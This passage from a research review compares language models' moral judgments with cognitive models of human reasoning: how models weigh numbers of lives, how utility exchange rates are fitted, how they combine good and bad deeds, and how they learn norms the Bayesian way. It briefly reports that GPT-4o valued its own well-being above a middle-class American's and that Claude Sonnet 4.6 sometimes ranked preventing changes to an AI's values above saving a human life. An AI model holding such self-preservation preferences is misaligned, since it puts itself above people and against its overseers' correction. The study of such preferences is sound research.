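Most language models seem to favor saving more lives. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, describe an earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto in which GPT-4 preferred saving the larger group more strongly than GPT-3.5 did. In their own experiment, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and found GPT substantially more utilitarian than people. GPT-4 mostly ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction, but did not balance deontological and utilitarian concerns when told to.

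The largest test of this kind is *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), by Zhijing Jin and others. It put Moral Machine dilemmas to 19 language models in more than 100 languages and compared six preferences with people's, including the preference for saving more lives. Agreement with people varied considerably between languages. According to Engel and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was closest to people overall and GPT-4o-mini was furthest from them. An overall score may not show how closely a model matches people on the number of lives, because the model may be close to them on that preference and far from them on age or social status.

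Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, also studied the reasons language models give for their choices. They wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car, with one to five people in each group, and had another language model sort the reasons in each answer into 16 types. All the language models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger for more capable models. Part of the difference between equal and unequal groups is automatic, because "save more lives" can't be a reason when both options save the same number.

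The unequal groups in this study were one against two and one against five, which is a narrow range for identifying how value grows with the number of lives. If value grows logarithmically, a language model that saves two people over one 73% of the time should save five over one 91% of the time. The prediction is 95% if value grows with the square root and 98% if it grows linearly. Telling the closest of these predictions apart would take several hundred independent answers, and repeated runs of the same few dilemmas are not independent.

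*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring a full curve. It varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1 and kept the people otherwise neutral. When the dilemma was in text, most of the models followed an S-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. If its log odds of acting rise linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, it would act half the time when acting saves about five people for each one sacrificed.

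An S-shaped curve is consistent with logarithmic value, but a noisy threshold would produce a similar curve. Extending the range to 1,000:1 would help distinguish the two, because the logarithmic curve keeps rising after the threshold curve levels off. Llama's 60% may already be close to its ceiling, or it may rise further at higher ratios.

When the same dilemmas were presented as images, many of the curves flattened. Captions describing the images had little effect, so the extra detail does not seem to be the cause. A language model's apparent sensitivity to numbers can thus depend heavily on the format. One possible reason is that the model has to count the people in a picture, whereas the text states the number.

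### Utilities from forced choices

The best-known attempt to measure how language models value lives comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair came up 20 times, ten in each order.

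They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.25, the better one wins 76% of the time.

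The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferences on pairs held back from the fitting with 92.0% accuracy. The same procedure reached only 50.3% on a program that answered at random, as Mazeika and colleagues report in a later version of the paper. In the largest language models, choices among three outcomes were intransitive less than 1% of the time. Wasson and colleagues, by contrast, found that many sets of moral choices don't fit a single ranking, but their sets contained only moral violations, many of them close in seriousness. Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, which are much easier to rank consistently.

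To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the utility of N units of each good X, such as lives saved in a given country:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

The logarithmic curve often fitted very well. This is the most direct evidence on a language model's value function, and it favors diminishing value over linear value. It is weaker evidence for a logarithmic function specifically, because Mazeika and colleagues describe only the logarithmic fit for quantities, although they compared two curves for how language models discount delayed money. They also excluded any good whose utilities fitted the curve poorly. This is sensible for calculating exchange rates, but goods with a threshold would be among the first excluded.

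An exchange rate is the number of lives from one group that has the same utility as a given number from another. If the two groups have the same slope a, then N lives from group X match M lives from group Y when

N / M = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly 10 in the United States, and that one atheist life was worth roughly 10 Christian lives. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American. These results attracted wide attention and are easy to misread.

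The exchange rate depends on the gap between b_Y and b_X divided by the slope a, which measures scope sensitivity. If the gap is 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 to 1 when a is 1 and 12 to 1 when a is 0.2. Yet two language models with these slopes and the same variances would have the same preference when choosing between one life in each group. A ratio of ten can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives. Papers that report an exchange rate should also report the slope.

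### What happens when the language model can say "no preference"?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal values came partly from forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score.

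*Utility Engineering* answers part of this objection in an appendix, which argues that language models already express indifference in a forced choice by picking the same letter whichever option it labels. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. But it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the utilities fit much better across many language models.

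If GPT-4o had treated nationalities as it treated $3,000 and the car, averaging would have produced exchange rates close to 1. So a habit of favoring certain answer letters probably doesn't explain the 10-to-1 ratio. Two explanations of the neutral answers remain. GPT-4o may have only a slight leaning between countries, which decides its answer when nothing else can. Or training may have taught it to declare all lives equal when it has that option, without removing the leaning. Mazeika and colleagues expected something like this, noting that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright.

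The two experiments don't settle which is right. Khan and colleagues give one average score per country and no exchange rates, so their result is about whether groups count equally, not how value grows with the number of lives. A useful follow-up would keep the neutral option and add lives to one side until GPT-4o stops choosing "No preference". If the 10-to-1 ratio reflects a value that guides its choices, GPT-4o should prefer one Japanese life to five American lives even when it could stay neutral. If it picks the five American lives instead, the ratio comes from forcing a choice.

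The original question is also ambiguous because it asks which of two states of the world is preferable, without saying that choosing one group condemns the other. A report that a thousand people recovered from a terminal illness also implies that a thousand people were ill. A language model's choice might therefore reflect which report is better news, and that could depend on its expectations about each country.

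Forcing a choice between two options can also hide a preference for compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two options to each dilemma, a compromise and one that reframed the problem. Language models usually chose one of the new options when people did, but followed people much less often when they kept to one of the original two. In the war dilemmas, people's compromises showed how they weighed soldiers against civilians, which a yes-or-no version would have missed.

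### Exchange rates in a news article and a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording changed their results. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels and rephrased questions, and when the question followed long stretches of unrelated software code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They had five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason before answering, and they compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context.

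The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Nuclear war, for example, stayed near the bottom whatever the language model was writing. The ratios between the outcomes' utilities were less stable. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest and smallest ratios. For the typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest on average, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

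The ratios they call exchange rates compare utilities, not numbers of lives. If U(N) = ln(N) + 3, for example, one life has a utility of 3, and doubling that utility takes about 20 lives, not two. The ratio also becomes very large when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which probably explains why it changed by a factor of more than 155 for one pair in twenty in Mistral Small 4. The figure of 2.47 shows that the utilities depend on context, but we can't use it to predict how much GPT-4o's 10-to-1 ratio would change.

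The rankings of human lives are more informative about groups. They cover averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. Between contexts, the rankings correlated at 0.98 on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.95 for Mistral Small 4, but only 0.80 for Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model that always ranked averting a death above adding a year would average about 0.75 even if it ordered the regions at random within each of those two categories in every context. Claude and Mistral therefore seem to have a fairly steady order of regions, but Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B may have almost none.

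Claude's other trade-offs varied with the context, even though its order of regions stayed steady. When it was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. The human benefit was the same each time, so no function of the number of lives can explain the change. Nor can such a function explain the shifts that Sauter and Schirmer produced by rewording a dilemma without changing its consequences.

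None of the outcomes for the seven regions averted more than one death, so they provide little evidence about scope sensitivity. No published study appears to have fitted the linear, power, logarithmic and threshold functions to the same choices by a current language model, using enough different numbers of lives to tell which function fits best.

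## Do language models add up a person's good and bad deeds as people do?

A person's good and bad deeds differ in kind and size, so a judge can't simply count them, as one can with lives. Judging the whole person requires a rule for combining them. Psychologists call formal versions of such rules information-integration models. These models assign each deed a value and combine the values into one judgment.

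The simplest rules add or average the values of a person's deeds. Suppose someone has done one deed worth +3 and we then learn of a second worth +1. The sum rises from 3 to 4, but the average falls from 3 to 2, so a judge who averages thinks slightly less of the person after learning of the smaller good deed. Other rules are averages that give some deeds more weight. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the same records.

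| | +3 | +3, +1 | +3, −1 | +1, +1 | −3, +1 | −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average, worst deed counts double | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1 | −1.67 | −1 |
| Average, most extreme deed counts double | 3 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1 | −1.67 | −1 |

Adding and averaging rank people with two deeds each in the same order, because the average of two deeds is always half their sum. Distinguishing these two rules requires comparing people with different numbers of deeds. The other two rules can be distinguished with two deeds each. Under both adding and averaging, a great virtue with a small wrong (+3, −1) scores the same as two small virtues (+1, +1). The two small virtues score higher if the worst deed counts double, and lower if the most extreme deed counts double.

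### People give the worst deed extra weight

In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), 81 students rated 16 wrongs one at a time, from keeping a dime found in a phone booth to poisoning a neighbor's barking dog. Another 138 students rated pairs of these wrongs. The predictions of a model that adds or averages the two wrongs in each pair with fixed weights correlated with the pairs' average ratings at 0.94 in one experiment and 0.95 in another.

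In Birnbaum's first experiment, a second wrong changed the rating less when the first was already serious, and 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern individually. If people added or averaged, the second wrong would shift the rating by the same amount whatever the first was, so neither model fits. The pattern persisted when Birnbaum removed the two worst deeds from the analysis and when he relabeled the scale to leave more room at the bad end, so it didn't arise simply because ratings had reached the bad end of the scale.

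He proposed that the gap between the two wrongs also counts. Leaving out an adjustment for their order, the equation is

rating = average of the two values − ω × (gap between the values) / (sum of the values)

with ω at about 2.5. On a nine-point scale where lower is worse, pocketing a waitress's tip had a value of 4.85 and poisoning the dog 1.95. Their average is 3.40, and the gap takes off another 1.07, which leaves 2.33, much closer to the dog than to the tip. This equation cut the squared error by more than half. An average that gives worse deeds more weight did equally well in the first experiment but not in the second.

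Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) extended the work to judgments of people who had done both good and bad things, in a paper subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, report that Riskey and Birnbaum found that the worst deed dominates the judgment and good deeds only partly make up for it.

*Principles of moral accounting* (Johnson and Ahn, 2021), a later series of experiments, found that good deeds only partly make up for bad ones. Someone who drops two pounds of litter and then picks up two pounds has done no net harm, but people still assigned some blame in cases like this. Picking up four pounds helped little more than picking up two, and on average people still gave no praise. People also judged someone more harshly when the good deed came before the harm, which neither a sum nor a plain average can explain,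 since neither depends on order.

Other evidence favors averaging. In *Testing the moral algebra of two Kohlbergian informers*, Hommers, Lewand and Ehrmann (2012) told people what someone was thinking when facing a moral dilemma and asked how many months in prison that person deserved. Because they presented the thoughts both singly and in combination, they could distinguish adding from averaging, and the answers supported averaging. Justin Landy and Alexander Perry studied character traits such as honesty and compassion. Their Cognitive Science Society paper, *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, describes overall evaluations as roughly the unweighted average of everything people know about someone.

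A trait is a summary of many deeds, so people may treat a list of traits more evenly than a list of acts. Landy and Adriazola (2026), in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, reviewed the field and concluded that people average the information they have about a person, giving more weight to the negative, though they note that the research is limited. People may also use more than one rule. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, fitted averaging models and models based on Bayes' rule to each participant's answers, and concluded that people judge virtue and vice by different methods.

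### Ten language models and 160 invented people

Zhang and colleagues built Moral Composition Arena to find out which rule language models follow. They started with 229 acts, each described in one sentence and most taken from published psychology studies. The acts cover five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In May 2026, ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, first when each person had done one act and then when each had done two.

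Each language model made about 1,713 choices between single acts and 1,200 between people who had each done two acts, for a total of 29,134 choices across all ten models. The choices were converted into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every competitor starts with the same rating (here 1000), and each winner takes points from the loser, taking more if the result is surprising.

Zhang and colleagues built the two-act profiles from 20 of the acts, using one extreme virtue, one minor virtue, one minor wrong and one extreme wrong from each area of morality. One extreme virtue is pulling a stranger and an infant from a burning car, and one minor wrong is having drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. Pairing every act with every act from the other areas gives 160 profiles.

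For each language model, the researchers added up the model's ratings of a profile's two acts and used the sum to predict its rating of the whole profile. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variance. But the models rated profiles with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong 35 points higher on average than profiles with two minor virtues, although the average sums were almost equal (2,119 and 2,120). All ten models rated the first kind of profile higher, and so did the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, by 38 points.

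A 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons under the Elo formula. The true share could be larger, because each profile took part in only 15 comparisons, so its rating had little chance to move far from 1000.

In the negative case, an extreme wrong paired with a minor virtue ranked below two minor wrongs, though the two pairs' sums were less closely matched. Both the positive and negative results fit a rule that gives extra weight to the most extreme deed. A rule that gives extra weight only to the worst deed, which is closer to what Birnbaum's studies found in people, predicts the negative result but predicts the opposite of the positive one.

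A sensible reason to weigh extreme deeds heavily is that the question was which *person* is better, and deeds are evidence about character. Many decent people have had a drink during work hours, but few people would climb into a burning car, so the rescue is stronger evidence.

### Why 73% doesn't settle the rule

Almost any rule by which better deeds improve the judgment will look additive in a linear fit. For example, across all 16 ordered pairs of the values −3, −1, +1 and +3, the plain sum correlates at 0.98 with a rule that counts the worst deed double and at 0.99 with a rule that counts the most extreme deed double. Real data from Birnbaum's students showed the same thing.

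If a language model simply added, a profile's rating should rise by one point for each extra point in the sum, giving the straight line a slope of 1. The average slope was only 0.86. To check whether the rating procedure caused the shortfall, Zhang and colleagues created an artificial judge, a short program that takes a language model's single-act ratings as the true values, adds them, and always picks the person with the higher total. They ran it through both rounds of comparisons ten times for each language model, as in parameter recovery. Its slope was 0.97, so the procedure accounts for only a little of the shortfall. Correcting for it raises the language models' average slope to 0.89.

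Real language models, however, are less consistent than this artificial judge, which is perfectly consistent. Their inconsistent choices add noise to the single-act ratings. Noise in a predictor flattens the fitted slope, so it may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

The 35-point premium is better evidence against simple addition because it comes from comparing profiles with matched sums. It hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the straight line with a flexible curve (35.4 points), and it rose to 40.1 when they compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other.

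Errors in the values that go into the sum are a more serious worry. Suppose a rescue is rated +3 on its own, but the judge really values it at +4. If the rescuer has also committed a −1 wrong, the ratings give a total of 2, the same as for someone with two +1 virtues. A judge who only adds would put the rescuer at 3 and choose the rescuer, which would look like giving extra weight to extreme deeds. No curve fitted to the sums can correct this, because the error is in the individual values.

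Such an error could easily arise here, since we can't tell how far ahead an act is when it wins nearly all its comparisons. In 24 of 200 cases, one of the 20 acts won or lost every comparison a language model made with it. Dropping the affected profiles raised the premium to 42.6 points, which is reassuring, but an act that won 14 of 15 comparisons is hardly better measured. Zhang and colleagues report only the slope for their artificial judge, not its premium, which would show how many of the 35 points the procedure can produce by itself.

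In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) showed how wrong input values can make the wrong model correlate better with the data. He invented a perfectly additive table of job ratings. A linear model correlated with the ratings at 0.933, and an incorrect multiplicative model correlated at 0.998. The linear model had the lower correlation only because it used the job features' original numbers instead of the values implied by the ratings.

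His remedy was to estimate the values from the combined judgments and test whether replacing one item with another always has the same effect. The 160 profiles would allow this test, which doesn't use the single-act ratings. If a language model adds, replacing a minor virtue with a rescue should raise a profile's rating by the same amount whether the other act is a minor wrong or another minor virtue.

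The premium is also estimated from only 20 acts. The "minor virtues" range from reading tributes to veterans to volunteering in isolation wards during a deadly epidemic. The published margins of error don't account for the choice of acts, and another set of 20 might give a noticeably different number.

### Twenty-five people

Zhang and colleagues also gave 25 people a questionnaire. In five of the questions, adding up the deeds gave an obvious answer, as when one profile had two extreme virtues and the other had two minor ones. On these, people chose the profile that the language models rated higher 91% of the time. Another five questions compared a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to one with two minor virtues. People agreed with the models on only 62% of these choices, and the margin of error included 50%, while all ten models rated the same profile higher in every case.

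Differences in measurement exaggerate the contrast between divided people and unanimous models. A language model's preferred profile was the one with the higher rating after many comparisons, so even a slight leaning would count as a vote, whereas each person answered each question once. It is fairer to compare the models with the majority of people, who agreed with them on all five questions, in proportions ranging from 56% to 72%. People also took the questionnaire in Chinese or English, while the models saw only English.

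The human answers contain a hint of something more interesting than indecision. If all 125 answers were independent, the margin of error would run from about 54% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues allowed for each person having answered five questions, and theirs runs from 49% to 76%. The wider range implies that a person's five answers tended to go the same way. Some of the 25 probably favored the extreme virtue fairly consistently and others the cleaner record, in which case no single rule would describe them. (A strong opinion about one act that appeared in several questions could have the same effect.)

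Earlier research doesn't clearly predict which way the result would go in a larger sample. Birnbaum's work suggests that the minor wrong should weigh heavily. But Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (2025), found that when people compare two individuals side by side, the size of a good deed makes more difference than the size of a bad one. The gap in praise between donors of 520 and 410 cans of food was bigger than the gap in blame between thieves of the same amounts. The arena also uses side-by-side comparisons.

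A full study fitting the rules to people's judgments would start with the same 20 acts and 160 profiles. One person could rate them all in 180 answers, which would be enough to compare the four rules for that person and test each rule on profiles left out of the fitting. Each language model should rate every act and profile several times on the same scale, so that a slight preference doesn't look like a firm one. People and models should both be told the order in which the deeds happened, with the good deed sometimes first and sometimes last.

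The study would also need profiles with one deed and with three, because two-deed profiles alone can't distinguish adding from averaging. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, used such a design to study decisions about a vaccine, presenting its price, risk and effectiveness singly, in pairs and all together. His data ruled out both adding and averaging with fixed weights. A much smaller first test could be to ask a language model whether a person who pulled a family from a burning car is morally better or worse than one who did the same and also gave away a sandwich.

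## Do language models learn a new norm from a few examples as Bayesian learners do?

The rules in the earlier sections, such as not cutting in line and not touching other people's property, are familiar, and language models have been trained on many discussions of them. Newcomers to an office or a country also meet rules that nobody has explained, and often have to work them out from seeing a few people get into trouble for breaking them.

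Suppose a new employee hears a manager tell someone off for eating fish at their desk. The rule might forbid only smelly food, or it might forbid all food. Say that people in this office bring in 12 kinds of food, four of which smell. Bayesian norm learning treats the problem as a choice between candidate rules, using the same calculation that an observer can use to infer someone's goals:

P(rule | n examples) ∝ P(rule) × (1 / size)^n

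Here "size" is the number of kinds of case that the rule forbids. A rule that doesn't cover all the examples gets a probability of zero. If the two rules seem equally likely at first, the narrow one has a probability of 0.75 after one example and 0.96 after three. This preference for the smallest rule that covers all the examples is called the size principle. If the manager objected to all food and the reprimands fell on the 12 kinds at random, the probability of three in a row about smelly food would be 1 in 27.

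Priors can delay the narrowing. If the employee starts out 90% sure that the rule covers all food, the narrow rule has a probability of only 25% after one example, but 75% after three. Young children show this pattern when they learn words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to Dalmatians. After one example they extended the word to dogs in general, and after three they used it only for Dalmatians.

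The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, as Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) state in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*. If the manager notices food only when it smells, every reprimand will be about smelly food under either rule, so the employee learns nothing about which rule is right and should keep the prior.

### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. It is wrong to break a promise, but few people think they must stop others from breaking theirs. Nativists such as the legal scholar John Mikhail argue that people must have an innate moral grammar, because children pick up distinctions like this without being taught them. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed the size principle as an alternative explanation. Cases of causing an outcome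 are a subset of cases of causing or allowing it, so a child who only hears people scolded for causing it should infer the narrower rule.

In their experiments, people saw examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When the examples described someone causing an outcome, people applied the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same kind, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. They extended the rule to such failures only when the examples included some.

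People inferred from a single example that a rule was only about acts. The size principle can't easily explain this on its own. If the broader rule covers twice as many cases, one example raises the probability of the narrower rule only from 50% to 67%, so people must already have expected rules to be about acts. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learned this expectation from the other rules they know, and call it an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like.

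Suppose a learner knows nine rules that forbid only acts and one that also forbids allowing an outcome, and expects new rules to follow the same proportions. The chance that the next rule forbids allowing is then 10%. It rises to 18% if the learner sees one more rule against allowing, and to 31% with three more. Ayars and Nichols found shifts in this direction in people. Those who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule the same way than those who had learned only one, or three rules about acts. In a third study, people who saw examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. An innate bias would predict these shifts only if experience could change it.

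### Whom a rule binds

A learner also has to work out who must follow a rule. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants in two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the statement "This is against the rule" about each one. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

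If people automatically assume that rules apply only within a group, the sizes of the groups shouldn't affect their answers. The size principle predicts that group size does matter, because four violators from a small minority would be a striking coincidence if the rule applied to everyone. The table compares people's answers with the predictions of a learner who starts with equal priors.

| Size of the group with the four violators | 20% of the island | 50% | 80% |
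|---|---|---|---|
| People who applied the rule to the other group | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| Prediction with equal priors | 0.2% | 6% | 29% |

People moved in the direction the equation predicted, but they extended the rule far more readily than it implied. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward inclusive rules. However, no single prior would fit these averages. The prior would have to favor the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the 28%, but by only a little over 2 to 1 to produce the 48%.

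A different adjustment works better. Let θ measure how much each example counts:

log odds of the inclusive rule = log of the prior odds + θ × n × ln(group's share of the island)

When θ is 1, the equation is the size principle, and when θ is 0, the examples don't favor the narrower rule at all. With equal priors and a θ of 0.15, it gives 28%, 40% and 47%, very close to what people did. By this reading, people had no bias toward inclusive rules, but gave four examples together a little more than half the weight that the size principle gives one. (The adjusted equation does worse on a fourth version, in which the whole island belonged to one group. It predicts 50%, while 71% of people applied the rule more widely.) The same averages could come from a mixture of people who respond strongly to group size and people who ignore it. Each person saw only one size, so the data are consistent with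 either explanation.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to limit the rule to one group when the violators came from a 20% minority (33% of responses) than when they came from an 80% majority (18%). Five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone in both cases.

People also draw conclusions from which rules a teacher chooses to state. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a book containing only two rules for mice. People rated the permissibility of entering the green barn at 1.93 out of 6 when the book allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, and at 5.74 when it banned them from those two. They apparently assumed that a teacher who lists permissions is forbidding everything else. In similar experiments reported in *Unspoken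 Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) found that people were less ready to treat an unmentioned act as allowed if it might be harmful.

### Is this rational moral learning?

Rules about ribbons and barns have little to do with morality. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments on doing and allowing, accepts that narrow generalization makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws. But it argues that people should ask what a moral rule is for and extend it to cases where that purpose applies. Someone who understands why it is wrong to poison a dog also has a reason to stop the dog from eating poison, whatever examples they have seen.

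May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, finds Nichols's account promising but incomplete. He points out that people often wrong each other by omission, as with unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain broad rules as well as narrow ones. He also doubts that statistical learning explains why many Americans came to accept gay people. He thinks many of them changed their minds because they noticed an inconsistency between loving a gay relative and condemning other gay people, not because they saw new examples.

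The calculation also begins with a list of candidate rules already expressed in terms such as "cause" and "allow", and doesn't explain where those concepts come from. A good fit shows only that children *could* learn the distinction this way. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, adds that research on moral learning needs to distinguish between learning from others and learning about them. The island experiment seems to be about the second, since a person can work out that Glerks mustn't wear ribbons without coming to think that wearing ribbons is wrong.

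May suggests that if AI systems don't learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count against Nichols's account. This would be weak evidence, though, because a language model has already been trained on text about a vast number of rules and may start with very different priors from a child's.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. There is a mathematical reason to expect it to look Bayesian. Training texts follow many different hidden patterns, and the most accurate way to predict the next token, on average, is to weigh the patterns by how well they explain the text so far:

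P(next token) = sum over patterns of P(next token | pattern) × P(pattern | text so far)

The last factor is the same kind of probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to a rule, so a well-trained network should come close to Bayesian learning on text like its training data. It may not do so on an unusual prompt about islanders, and later training on people's preferences can change its predictions further.

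If a language model learns norms as the Bayesian account describes, it should interpret a rule more narrowly as similar examples accumulate, and more broadly after a single example from outside the narrow rule. It should also stop narrowing its interpretation when it learns that someone picked the examples from only one group. The order of independent examples shouldn't matter, so giving more weight to early or late evidence, a tendency Guiomar and colleagues measured in their button game, would depart from the theory.

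### Hidden norms in a debate

Early work on how language models infer norms used familiar norms. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) gave language models an acceptable and an objectionable action and had them state the norm that explained the difference. Human judges rated the answers quite low for relevance, but the models are long out of date.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested deliberately arbitrary, non-moral norms that no language model could have read about, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Two veteran agents running on GPT-5-nano follow a norm while discussing difficult exam questions. Reading their reasoning would help a newcomer running on the small Gemma 3 4B answer the questions, but they reply only "No response." whenever its message breaks the norm.

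A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a step in which a language model studied the veterans' messages and edited the newcomer's to match. Compliance rose considerably, although it depended on the type of norm and on the model doing the editing. The newcomer may therefore have failed at first partly because nothing prompted it to look for a norm.

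In the more revealing experiment, the veterans had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these as well as the norm, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm required a certain symbol, but the model wrote that it required that symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". If each quirk belonged to only one veteran, this is a mistake by Bayesian standards, because some acceptable messages would have broken a rule that required every quirk.

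Copying a harmless quirk can still be a sensible precaution for a learner who isn't sure of the rule. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the veterans quirks such as opening with a sonnet. They cite evidence that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The language models kept copying, and both their compliance and their accuracy fell, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models. The word limit may have caused some of the drop directly, since one of the instructions the researchers adapted into norms asks for more than 400 words.

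These results suggest that the language models don't reliably separate a rule from whatever happens to accompany it. But they don't test the size principle, because compliance rates don't measure the probability a model assigns to each candidate rule, or how that probability changes with more examples.

### Fitting the equation to a language model

The island experiment would suit language models well, with new group names in case Hibbles and Glerks appear in their training data. For example, a town could have 20 Tovans and 80 Merrits, with the same share of each group wearing ribbons. An inspector picks people at random from everyone who has broken an unknown rule, and everyone picked is wearing a ribbon. The researcher then asks the language model for the chance that a Merrit with a ribbon is also breaking the rule. In the last column of the table, the inspector has checked only Tovans.

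| Learner | One Tovan | Four Tovans | Four Tovans, then a Merrit | Four Tovans, only Tovans checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the size principle | 64% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Bayesian who ignores how the inspector chose | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Assumes that rules stay within a group | low | low | high | low |
| Judges by similarity to the examples | low | low | slightly higher | low |

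The first two learners start 90% sure that the rule applies to everyone. Only the first both narrows the rule after four Tovans and leaves it broad when the inspector has checked nobody else. The third and fourth learners differ in how much they learn from one Merrit.

Researchers could measure the prior directly by asking for the chance before giving any examples. They could then vary the number of examples and the size of the groups to estimate θ for each language model, and compare it with the 0.15 that fits the adults' averages. To find out whether 0.15 describes any individual, they would need to give people the same items, with several group sizes for each person. They should test current language models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasons could simply carry out the Bayesian calculation.

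A moral version would replace the ribbon with an act that hurts someone, such as locking a neighbor's animals out in the cold. Partington and colleagues expect people to have different priors about morally charged rules, and cite research suggesting that children apply moral norms to everyone but conventions only to a group. If the Bayesian account is right, moral content should change the prior but leave θ about the same. A language model that never concludes that a rule against cruelty applies only to Tovans, no matter how many Tovans the inspector picks, might simply have a very strong prior.

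To test the distinction between doing and allowing, the examples could be people who put a cup on the town's sundial, and the test case could be someone who sees a cup there and leaves it. Half of the prompts would first teach three other rules that forbid allowing an outcome. A language model that forms overhypotheses as people do should be more likely to say that leaving the cup breaks the rule when given those prompts than when given the others.

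## Can a language model supply the inputs to a cognitive model?

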